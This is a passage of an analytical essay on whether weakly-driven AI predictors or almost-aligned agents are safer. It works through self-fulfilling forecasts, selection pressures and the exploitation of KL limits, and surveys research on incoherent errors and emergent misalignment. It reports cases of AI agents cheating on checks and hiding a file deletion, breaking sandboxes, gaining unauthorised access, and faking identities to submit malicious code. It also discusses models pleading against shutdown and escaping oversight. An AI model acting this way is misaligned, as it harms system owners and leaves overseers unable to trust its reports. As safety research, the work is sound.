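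Those 1,000 changed prescriptions do very little direct harm. Suppose doctors prescribe the new drug whenever the predictor gives it more than a 50% chance of being better, and the honest probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A lean of 0.1 percentage points again changes about 1,000 prescriptions, all for patients whose honest probability was just below 50%. Each of these patients becomes about 0.1 percentage points less likely to get the better drug, so about one patient in a million misses out on it because of the lean. Random errors of the same size would do about as much harm.

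The serious harm comes from outcomes that depend on the total. Suppose the health ministry gives a five-year national contract to whichever drug has more prescriptions. If the lean moves 1,000 prescriptions from the older drug to the newer one, the gap changes by 2,000, which decides the contract if the older drug would otherwise have led by less. Rounding the predictor's answers to whole percentages wouldn't help, because the lean would then change only one answer in ten, but by a full point, so the average shift would be the same.

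Scale amplifies a weak drive much less when every step of a plan has to succeed. If an escape from human oversight takes 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds about once in a million attempts. Raising each chance to 50.1% makes success only 4% more likely. A drive this weak could be enough to win a close contract, but it would need some other amplifier to carry out a long plan.

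### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast is performative if announcing it changes the chance of the event. The usual way to reward honest forecasts is with a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability. Performative forecasts undermine this method because its guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome.

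Suppose the lung drug has a 30% chance of running out if the predictor announces no risk, and every extra point of announced risk raises that chance by half a point, because clinics stockpile. If the announced risk is $q$, the real chance is $f(q) = 0.3 + 0.5q$. The only forecast that stays correct once published is 60%. Now score the forecast by the squared difference between it and the outcome, counting a shortage as 1 and no shortage as 0. The expected penalty is

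$$f(q)(1-q)^2 + (1-f(q))\,q^2 = 0.3 - 0.1q.$$

The correct forecast, a 60% chance of a shortage, gets a penalty of 0.24. Forecasting a certain shortage gets a penalty of only 0.20, even though the drug then runs out just 80% of the time. A forecaster trained on such results would learn to exaggerate, because doing so makes the shortage more likely and so easier to predict.

When several forecasts would each be correct once published, the same rule favours the one with the most predictable outcome, regardless of what happens to the patients. In the earlier example, where a shortage forecast of either 5% or 80% would make itself true, the rule favours 5%, with a penalty of about 0.05 against 0.16. But if hoarding made a shortage 99% certain, the rule would favour announcing 99%, with a penalty of about 0.01.

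Consequence-invariant training removes this pressure, since it never scores a forecast by what happens after release. But when several forecasts would each prove correct if announced, a residual drive can still affect which one the predictor gives. Suppose clinics start hoarding when the announced risk reaches 30%, which raises the chance of a shortage from 5% to 80%. A careless scaffold might take the predictor's first guess, have the predictor estimate the risk if that figure were announced, and repeat with each new estimate until it stops changing. A first guess of 29.95% would end at 5% and one of 30.05% would end at 80%, so a drive that shifted the first guess by just 0.1 points could raise the actual chance of a shortage by 75 points.

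The scaffold's written criteria should prevent this, but it matters which criterion the designers pick. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold to rank candidate forecasts either by predicted harm or by how closely each one matches the outcome predicted if it is announced. Suppose the scaffold announces only whole percentages, and a slight lean makes the predictor estimate that announcing 5% would lead to a 5.1% risk. If it estimates that announcing 80% would lead to a risk of exactly 80%, ranking by closeness selects the 80% forecast and makes the shortage likely. Ranking by harm still selects 5%, because a lean of 0.1 points is too small to change the order.

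### What consequence-invariance rules out

Bengio and colleagues illustrate their symmetry condition with a random walk. A marker sits on a whole number and moves one place left or right at each step. Its chance of moving right equals the probability the predictor announces, within limits of 25% and 75%. Every forecast between those limits is therefore correct, so a predictor can steer the marker without losing accuracy.

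The rules of the walk stay the same if left and right change places. A consequence-invariant predictor has to respect that symmetry. Let $b(z)$ be its announced probability of moving right, minus one half. The condition requires

$$b(-z) = -b(z),$$

so any push at one position comes with an equal and opposite push at the mirror position, and there is no push at zero.

| Steering pattern | Push at 2 | Push at −2 | Does the condition allow it? |
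|---|---|---|---|
| Always to the right | right | right | no |
| Towards 5 from both sides | right | right | no |
| Towards 0 from both sides | left | right | yes |
| Away from 0 on both sides | right | left | yes |

The condition rules out steering towards 5 or any other fixed target except zero. Bengio and colleagues point out that zero is an exception because the mirror leaves it where it is. A predictor that always pushes towards zero as hard as the limits allow keeps the marker within one place of zero 78% of the time.

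Even a weak push has a large effect if it always responds to the marker's position. After ten million steps, an unbiased marker is about 2,500 places from zero on average. If the predictor makes every step 0.1 percentage points more likely to go towards zero, the average distance is only about 250. Unlike the plan with 20 steps, this steering doesn't need any particular step to succeed, because later pushes make up for earlier bad luck.

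For example, the marker could be the new drug's lead over a rival with an identical record. A predictor that meets the condition can't favour the new drug as such. But it could keep the two drugs level, or widen whatever lead one of them first gained by chance, which might benefit only that drug's manufacturer.

A variation on the example removes the special position. The numbers form a circle, and a random draw decides where the marker starts after the predictor is released. All positions are alike before the draw, so a consequence-invariant predictor can't steer towards any particular one.

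Real situations seldom have such neat symmetries. Two drugs have different trial records, so there may be no way to swap them that leaves the past unchanged, and then the condition doesn't stop the predictor from favouring one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the protection depends on how many symmetries exist and whether the predictor's query language can express them, but they don't analyse this. The random-walk result also assumes that all possible released forecasts are equally likely in the prior and that the predictor meets the condition, which clean training doesn't guarantee.

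### Selection by results

A learner can start changing its own data even when its objective gives it no reason to. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed this with two simple tests.

In the first test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the learner guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be zero at the next step. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, guessing zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per step, while always guessing just above 0.5 for the second number gives about 1.25. The learner fails the test if it makes a less accurate guess now to make the next number easier to predict.

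In the second test, the learner plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point immediately but loses a full point at the next step. The learner's objective counts only the current reward, so it should always defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects, because that means it is giving up reward now to get more later.

With ordinary training, learners almost always passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and varies how fast they learn. The performance measure stayed the same, but learners in large populations now often failed. Learners that had made their own future easier tended to score better when the outer loop compared them, so the loop copied them. Larger populations and more frequent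 comparisons led to more failures.

A learner told to ignore the future may not learn to do so, even with no outer loop. One such learner used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, and in three of five runs it went on cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Its estimates were misleading because it usually repeated its previous move. A learner that defects 95% of the time gets an average reward of −0.45 when it defects, whereas one that cooperates 95% of the time gets −0.05 when it cooperates. Cooperation therefore looks better, although defecting would bring a higher reward at any single step.

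Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which a small network predicts what each user will click. Seeing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see visit less often. Adding the outer loop made the network accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and drove some types of user away faster. The extra change in interests appeared only in networks that were more than 60% accurate. Less accurate networks changed interests less with the outer loop than with ordinary training, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly competent before it can benefit from changing its users.

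The researchers tried to prevent the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. This worked well in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

These are toy environments, and the researchers gave each one a built-in opportunity to change the data. They still show why consequence-invariant training restricts how developers choose between saved versions. If LawZero's developers kept whichever version forecast most accurately after release, they would be running an outer loop of their own.

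Customers can also run a selection process, and a rule for developers won't stop them. Suppose one forecasting service in 1,000 exaggerates shortages enough to make them happen, and its record of correct forecasts leads hospitals to copy it 1.5 times as often as the others in each round of purchasing. After about 17 rounds, half the services in use will exaggerate. This could happen without anyone intending it, even if every developer followed the training rule.

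### A search through the predictor's answers

When an optimiser uses the predictor to choose between many plans, a slight bias in the predictor can greatly affect which plan is chosen. Suppose a scaffold uses the predictor to rate 1,000 plans for the lung clinics and adopts the highest-rated one. All the plans are equally good, and the ratings have random, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point. Ten of the plans favour the drug's manufacturer, and the predictor rates those one point too high on average. The scaffold selects one of the ten about 15% of the time, compared with 1% if it chose at random. If there were a million plans and 1% still favoured the manufacturer, it would select one of those nearly half the time.

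An optimiser can also cause harm by exploiting a predictor that has no drive. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, explains how this can happen when an agent with an imperfect goal has to keep a small KL divergence from a prediction of what a trusted person would do.

An agent can diverge little from the prediction of a person and still diverge greatly from the person. Suppose a trusted doctor never falsifies a record, but the predictor can't rule it out and gives each record a 1 in 1,000 chance of being falsified. The doctor's divergence from the predictor is only about 0.001. An agent that falsifies one record in 1,000 matches the prediction exactly, so its divergence from the predictor is zero. But its divergence from the doctor is infinite, because it sometimes does what the doctor never does.

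The main theorem shows how far an agent can take advantage of this. It assumes an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives shorter ones more weight. When something happens for the first time, there is a policy that scores almost as highly as possible on the agent's goal and whose divergence from the predictor, in bits, is less than about

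$$d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v\xi).$$

$K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that computes $x$, $U$ is the agent's goal, $E$ is the new event and $d$ is a small constant. The last term covers the product of $v$, the score the policy has to beat, and $\xi$, the probability the predictor assigned to the history so far.

In the proof, every program that predicts the person has a slightly longer counterpart that makes the same predictions until $E$ happens and then predicts that the person will pursue $U$ as effectively as possible. Both programs fit the past data equally well, because $E$ has never happened. If the second program is 100 bits longer, the predictor must give it at least $2^{-100}$ times the weight of the first. An agent that waits for $E$ and then pursues $U$ therefore diverges from the predictor by at most 100 bits over the rest of its life.

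One hundred bits is less than it sounds, because an agent that picks the best of 8,192 answers, as in the earlier example, uses that much in about nine answers. Spread over a million actions, one hundred bits is a ten-thousandth of a bit per action. A limit low enough to exclude the dangerous policy would also exclude most of what makes the agent useful.

More data about the person barely helps. It can rule out that their behaviour changed after past events, but it can't rule out a change after a new one, and simple new events keep occurring, such as the first day on which the drugs budget passes ten billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises more slowly than any computable function that grows without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training.

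The theorem proves that such a policy exists but doesn't guarantee that an agent will find it, and real predictors only roughly resemble the ideal one. Cohen and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral 8x7B as the predictor. Mixtral did not readily assign very low probability to simple behaviour, and an agent trained to stay close to Mixtral exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

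The proposed remedy is to replace the predictor with the imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. That imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. A program that predicts a sudden change in behaviour therefore can't make the new behaviour more likely, as long as one plausible model assigns zero probability to the person doing it. Like the ideal Bayesian predictor, this imitator needs too much computation to build exactly, so nobody has been able to test the remedy yet.

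### Asking for whole plans

The 2025 paper by Bengio and colleagues describes how somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, acting on the answer, giving it the resulting observations and asking again. This loop supplies the memory and persistence that the predictor lacks. It also lets a weak drive respond to each new situation, as the push towards zero does in the random walk.

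Asking once for a whole plan involves no loop, but it gives the predictor much more freedom than asking for one probability. If a plan for the lung clinics has 50 steps, with two equally good options at each, there are about a quadrillion equally good plans. A drive could determine all 50 choices in one answer without making the plan any less likely to succeed, so an official who checks only whether the plan would work won't notice.

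Ambitious goals add another problem, even for an honest predictor. Suppose the ministry asks what it would most likely have done if recorded deaths from lung disease had fallen by 90% within a year. Suppose this could happen only through a sudden cure or falsified records, each with a one-in-a-million chance. An honest predictor gives falsification a 50% chance. If a drive adds one in a million to the chance of falsification, the answer becomes 67%. This tiny error has a large effect because the question assumes something extremely unlikely. If the assumption is impossible, any answer is consistent with the rules of probability. A scaffold can reduce this risk by refusing questions whose assumptions fall below a minimum probability.

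The 2025 paper also suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. This would remove self-fulfilling forecasts, but it suits plans less well, since they are useful only if somebody carries them out. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues permits a search using tools such as databases and simulations only if the search improves the answer to the current question. If a network learns which searches to make, its training should reward better predictions, not effects on the world.

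### Is a predictor in use already an agent?

In a comment on the 2025 paper's online forum post, the user raymond d said that the paper draws this boundary between agents and other systems too sharply. The paper treats a chess-playing AI as goal-directed because it prefers winning. But a network trained only to classify chess moves by quality would become a chess player as soon as somebody used its classifications to choose moves, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

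Another commenter went further and argued that a system is an agent if people act on its advice in any way. Matt MacDermott, a co-author of the paper, replied that powerful agents are worrying because their outputs are selected to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. An agent's outputs therefore have to change if people plan to respond differently. An oracle, a system that only answers questions, chooses its answers by a standard such as truth, which doesn't depend on how anyone will respond. Acting on its answers changes what happens, but that doesn't mean the oracle chose them to cause that outcome.

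In the chess example, the critics are right that the whole system is an agent, and MacDermott is right that the network doesn't have to be one. Suppose someone tells the network that the player will always choose the lowest-rated move. A network that only judges the quality of moves gives the same ratings as before, and the player loses. A network that rates moves to make the player win reverses its ratings. MacDermott's criterion distinguishes these two networks. But if a program always plays the highest-rated move, the program and either network together try to win, and if one strong move is blocked, they look for another.

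The distinction matters for safety because people can remove the program, and an honest network has no reason to resist if they stop playing the moves. MacDermott accepted that a feedback loop around an oracle could produce dangerous agency as easily as long-term reinforcement learning does, though he thought asking for a single plan was much less worrying. In the same discussion, raymond d doubted that people could easily choose not to build agents, because any consistent way for an oracle's answers to affect the world might create one by accident, even without feedback.

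They also disagreed about how likely training is to produce an agent. MacDermott described a spectrum from systems trained on distant results, such as a company's share price over several years, to systems trained directly on their outputs, regardless of what those outputs cause. He expects far fewer agents at the second end. His critic agreed that the proposals are a step in the right direction, but thought that a system that learns to predict deceptive agents might use their methods itself, and that most of the safeguards would fail against superhuman abilities. Another commenter pointed out that less agentic training might need more computing power to reach the same ability, and that the extra power could restore some of the agency.

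MacDermott's reply assumes that developers have built the oracle as intended, and it explicitly sets aside self-fulfilling forecasts. But an almost goal-free predictor's answers do change slightly depending on how people will respond to them. For such a predictor, the dispute about a sharp line becomes a question of how much the answers change and how much the surrounding system amplifies the change.

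### When weak drives stay weak

For self-fulfilling forecasts, a short calculation gives the size of the amplification. Suppose each extra point of announced risk changes the real risk by $s$ points. If the predictor leans by $\delta$ points and then adjusts its forecast for the effect of announcing it, the forecast ends up

$$\frac{\delta}{1-s}$$

points away from the honest one. If nobody reacts to the forecast, $s$ is zero and the lean stays at its original size. At $s = 0.5$ the lean doubles, and at $s = 0.9$ it grows tenfold. If $s$ reaches 1, nothing pulls the forecast back, and a small lean can push it to an extreme.

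Some reactions shrink the lean instead. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision-warning system whose predictions become false because drivers brake. If the ministry orders enough to cut the risk of a shortage by one point for every extra point predicted, $s$ is −1 and the lean halves. Forecasts are therefore safest to publish when people ignore them or act to prevent what they predict, and riskiest when people rush to fulfil them.

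The other amplifiers have limits too. A thousand slightly biased prescriptions matter little unless something important depends on their combined effect. A bias can't spread through selection if neither developers nor customers choose predictors based on the results those predictors bring about. A drive has little opportunity to affect outcomes when the predictor answers narrow questions about likely events for people who compare only a few options.

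An almost aligned agent has less of this protection, because its job includes searching for plans, acting on them and responding to the results. Somebody has to add those abilities to a predictor, and can decide not to. But they would make the ministry's adviser more useful, so officials who begin by asking for single probabilities will have good reasons to start asking for plans.

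## Do today's imperfect AI systems err coherently or incoherently?

The comparison so far assumes that an imperfect predictor has weak, inconsistent drives, while an imperfect agent steadily pursues slightly wrong goals. Experiments can test this only indirectly, because LawZero is still building the Scientist AI and the language models that researchers can test are mixtures of predictor and agent. Developers first train these models to predict text, much of which people wrote for a purpose, and then reward them for completing tasks or giving answers that people like.

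### A steady part and a random part

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable AI will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They give a model the same question many times and split its error in two:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is the scatter of individual answers around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no consistent direction.

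Suppose the right forecast for the lung drug is 0.62 and an official asks three advisers for it again and again.

| Adviser's answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.0016 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.58 or 0.66, equally often | 0.62 | 0 | 0.0016 | 100% |
| 0.62 or 0.70, equally often | 0.66 | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 50% |

The table uses squared error. For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly use a version based on the KL divergence, and they got similar results with two other versions.

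The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and a coding test in which agents repair real software and are graded by automatic checks. Other questions covered risks from advanced AI, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

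In every setting, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. When asked one question about disconnection repeatedly, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To check, the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but substantially more incoherent.

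Length may partly result from incoherence, since an attempt that has gone wrong could run on for longer. When the researchers gave models a larger budget for reasoning, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all kinds of question. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

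"More incoherent" can be misleading here. If a larger model cuts bias² from 50 to 5 and variance from 50 to 15, its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 75%, even though it is less biased and less erratic.

Hägele and colleagues also report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, famous humans, other living things and organisations by intelligence, and another ranked them by coherence. The entities that seemed more intelligent to the first group seemed less coherent to the second. I don't put much weight on this because it is evidence about people's impressions.

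### What the split leaves out

Rare behaviour counts as incoherent under this measure even when it serves a purpose. Suppose an agent does its work properly 99 times out of 100 and deliberately sabotages it once, at random. If sabotage counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.01, of which bias² makes up 0.0001. The agent's error-incoherence is 99%, the same as if the failure had been accidental.

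A small bias can also matter more than a large variance when the effects of many decisions add up, as with the million prescriptions. Suppose each decision has a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.99. If the biases all point the same way and the random errors are independent, bias accounts for 99% of the expected squared error of the total over 10,000 decisions, even though the error in each decision looks almost entirely random.

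Averaging has the same effect. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. Officials could average a predictor's answers this way, since asking it the same question 32 times changes nothing in the world. Its steady errors would remain, and a residual drive would show up in them. They couldn't do the same with an agent's drug orders, because each order takes effect. Hägele and colleagues make the same point about irreversible actions, and expect incoherent agents to cause something like industrial accidents.

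The study's biggest limit for this comparison is that its tasks had clear right answers. Hägele and colleagues believe the training objectives matched what they were testing, so they measured how models fail when pursuing roughly the right goal. An almost aligned agent may instead have a badly specified objective. Hägele and colleagues expect the bias from such an objective to become the dominant error as models improve, because better training reduces the other errors but not that one.

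### Preferences that become more consistent

*Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a seemingly opposite trend, in which language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. The paper tests whether a single utility function could account for a model's choices across many scenarios.

Circular preferences fail the check. Suppose a model prefers the lung drug to a screening programme, screening to more nurses, and more nurses to the drug. No set of values can produce those three choices. A model that chose at random would have circular preferences for a quarter of all sets of three options, because two of the eight possible patterns are circular. A stricter check is whether the model values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

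These are only stated preferences, and *Utility Engineering* itself raises the question of whether models merely parrot opinions. Coherence alone can't settle this, because a model that parrots one sensible person will sound as coherent as that person. An honest predictor would also give coherent answers if asked which option most doctors prefer. The preferences count as a drive only if they change what the system does or predicts when nobody has asked about them.

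The two findings are compatible. Choosing between two outcomes is a short task, and Hägele and colleagues also found that larger models became more consistent on easy questions. A model could have stable preferences and still act on them erratically during a long task. This would not be very reassuring if the task consisted of many short decisions, all biased in the same direction.

### What prediction alone teaches

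Both studies mostly concern models that developers trained further after the prediction stage. One experiment by Hägele and colleagues tested something closer to a pure predictor. They trained small networks only to predict the records of an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. The networks got no reward for reaching the bottom. Each network then had to descend the surface by continuing from its own predictions.

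Larger networks got closer to the bottom, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there steadily. Incoherence also rose with every step.

This supports the idea that a predictor would pursue a goal unsteadily if it picked up that goal through imitation. It is less reassuring about which goal the predictor would pick up, because the records here all came from an optimiser with the intended target. The networks would presumably have learned a bad target just as quickly from records of an optimiser that had one.

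Ordinary text comes from many writers with conflicting purposes. Suppose the AI pleads to stay on in one in ten stories about an AI facing shutdown. A model that predicts such stories accurately will plead about one time in ten, which looks like a weak and inconsistent drive. But if the opening describes an AI that has resisted its operators before, pleading becomes much more likely, and the model will tend to stay in that character until the story ends. The inconsistency comes from mixing many characters, and anything that singles out one of them can remove it.

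Contextualization should weaken this effect in a Scientist AI, because the training data would present the pleading as something an author wrote. The model would learn that such stories exist without learning to answer as if it were their main character.

### A narrow fault that spreads

Further training can accidentally single out a character. Betley and colleagues showed that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

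In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers trained Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, on risky financial data. Its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A common explanation is that the model infers what kind of speaker it should be. Suppose it starts with odds of 1 to 999 that it should answer as a reckless adviser, and a reckless adviser is three times as likely as a careful one to write each training example. Ten examples multiply the odds by $3^{10}$, or 59,049, which raises the probability to 98%. The model then answers medical questions recklessly too, though none of the examples mentioned medicine.

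*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across test questions. An average rate of 40.7% could mean that a model answers every question badly 40.7% of the time, or that it always answers the same 40.7% of questions badly. Measured by squared error, error-incoherence would be 59% in the first case and zero in the second. The unevenness rules out the first case but still allows a wide range of values below 59%.

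Zhang and colleagues also found evidence of a shared cause inside the network. The narrow training shifted the network's internal activity in fairly similar ways on the training examples and on the unrelated test questions. The researchers tried different learning schedules but found no strong run that learned the narrow task just as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. The model's internal activity before the narrow training, including in the version trained only on prediction, also helped predict which questions it would later answer badly. So the prediction stage may already shape where a later fault appears.

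The Llama researchers tried to undo the damage by extracting a fixed pattern of activity that pushes the original model towards honesty, then adding it to the damaged model's activity. Two versions of this method cut the rate of misaligned answers to 24.2% and 20.8%, and both raised the honesty score above the original model's. About half of the bad answers remained, but one fixed correction would be unlikely to remove so many if they were unrelated accidents.

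A predictor could have a similar problem without anyone rewarding it for outcomes. If the software that prepares the Scientist AI's data wrongly entered one manufacturer's claims as facts, the predictor might learn to treat manufacturers' claims in general as reliable and overrate hundreds of drugs. These errors would be coordinated even though they came from a narrow fault and no drive caused them.

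### What agents do wrong now

Several groups test current agents for reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
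| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. The highest cheating rate in the paper's table is nearly 80 times the lowest, so frequent cheating is not inevitable in capable agents.

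Measured rates of cheating also depend on how thoroughly auditors look for it. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 22 models on a cybersecurity test and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes. Earlier audits had reported cheating in 0.3% of all logs from the same test and in 3.4% of successful attempts. The different denominators alone are unlikely to explain the gap.

When Kouremetis's team forbade cheating and threatened automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web for solutions towards probing the test's infrastructure. We would expect a system with an aim to try another route to the same result when one is closed.

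When today's AI systems err, their aim seems to be modest. Anthropic found that its model Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around safety checks or broken permission controls during internal use, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own, and the monitoring found no long-term strategic deception. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports that fit this pattern overall, with overeagerness the largest category at 43.4%. These are unverified complaints that a language model sorted into categories, so they are better evidence of what annoys people than of how often each problem occurs.

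Agents can also turn scattered faults into coordinated ones by copying each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The habit carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

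In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. If each agent independently has a 2% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one of the 256 does is 99.4%, so a large team will nearly always contain a cheater for others to copy.

Such groups don't always become incoherent on long tasks, either. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 700 OpenAI agents joining a multi-day attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked.

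### Why a low rate does not settle severity

In a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the older Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). This is a large improvement, even allowing for the fact that the newer model more often suspected it was being tested. But at a 3.1% rate, the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent scenarios of the same kind is still 96%.

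The measured rate of incidents can depend heavily on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. A first search covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests where internet access seemed possible, and found three of the cases, or one in 47,000. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found only the same four, or one in 120 million. Most of the added transcripts may have offered little opportunity for such access, so the second rate is a weaker measure of how the models behave when they have the opportunity.

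Those incidents also had an unusual cause. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. The models were wrong about where they were, which is a different fault from having the wrong goal, but the systems' owners still suffered the intrusion.

A single failure can be serious. In a July 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Mythos 5 created fake identities and used them to submit malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the behaviour severe. Inventing people to get code accepted takes several steps that fit together, so the behaviour is hard to explain as random error.

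In the collection of user reports, 40.7% of incidents did no real damage, 38.1% caused minor losses, 17.1% were costly to repair and 3.4% were irreversible or critical. If costly incidents are ten times as harmful as minor ones, and irreversible or critical incidents are ten times as harmful as costly ones, the 3.4% account for about 62% of the total harm. Eliminating only minor faults could therefore halve an agent's rate of misbehaviour but leave it almost as dangerous as before.

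According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, AISI warns that stronger models could cause worse consequences even if they cheat at the same rate, because they may find methods that are more harmful and harder to detect. AISI also treats its measured rates as lower bounds, since the language model that checks for cheating may miss some of it.

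### Which half of the assumption holds up

The evidence supports the claim about agents better than the claim about predictors. Agents from several developers tend to err in the same direction, towards passing a check or finishing a task, and this tendency persists despite warnings and changes of method. They are consistently pursuing a wrong goal, but it is narrow and usually ends with the task. That is much less than the lasting ambition that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and we can't tell from today's rates whether more capable agents would develop one.

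The Hot Mess results offer limited reassurance about predictors. Errors became more random as answers grew longer, but a predictor that returns one probability gives about the shortest answer possible, so its mistakes on any single question may be quite consistent. They would add up to a drive only if mistakes on different questions favoured the same outcome, and Hägele and colleagues measured consistency only within each question.

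Researchers could test this directly once LawZero has a working predictor. They could ask it several thousand unrelated questions, many times each, average out the random errors, and check whether the remaining errors favour any one outcome. Repeating the questions with a note that nobody will act on the answers would help to show whether such a pattern comes from a drive or a crude rule.

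## Which partial failure is easier to notice?

The health ministry can test a predictor without looking inside the network by comparing the predictor's forecasts with what happened and its answers with each other. These checks are good at finding large or careless errors, but a weak drive may not cause either kind.

### Comparing forecasts with events

A predictor is calibrated if about 70% of the statements it rates at 70% turn out to be true, and the same holds for every other percentage. Good calibration overall doesn't rule out a drive, because opposite errors can cancel. A predictor that overrates the new lung drug by five points and underrates its older rival by five could look perfectly calibrated until someone checks the questions about each drug separately.

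The smaller the bias, the more resolved questions a test needs. Suppose the true chance is 50% on every question and the predictor's answers are too high by $\delta$. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real bias (the test's "power"), the number of questions is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate, the 0.84 from the power, and 0.25 is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome at even odds.

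| Bias | Questions needed to test one suspected favourite | Questions needed on each of 1,000 possible favourites |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 200 | 600 |
| 5 points | 800 | 2,400 |
| 1 point | 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 0.1 points | 2 million | 6 million |

The middle column applies only if the testers already suspect which outcome the predictor favours. If they check 1,000 possible favourites at the 5% level, about 50 will look suspicious by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm at 5% across the whole search, they need a stricter threshold and about three times as many questions on each outcome.

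With 1,000 resolved forecasts a month, the ministry could find a five-point bias within a month, but it would need about 160 years to find a 0.1-point bias. It could collect outcomes much faster if doctors used the predictor for a million patients. But a 0.1-point bias across a million prescriptions can decide a national contract, so the ministry might sign the contract before it had enough evidence to detect the bias.

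These figures also assume the outcomes are independent. Patients in the same epidemic tend to do well or badly together, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million unrelated events. A failed test also doesn't prove that the predictor has a drive, since gaps in the trial data can bias a predictor without one.

### Questions without usable answers

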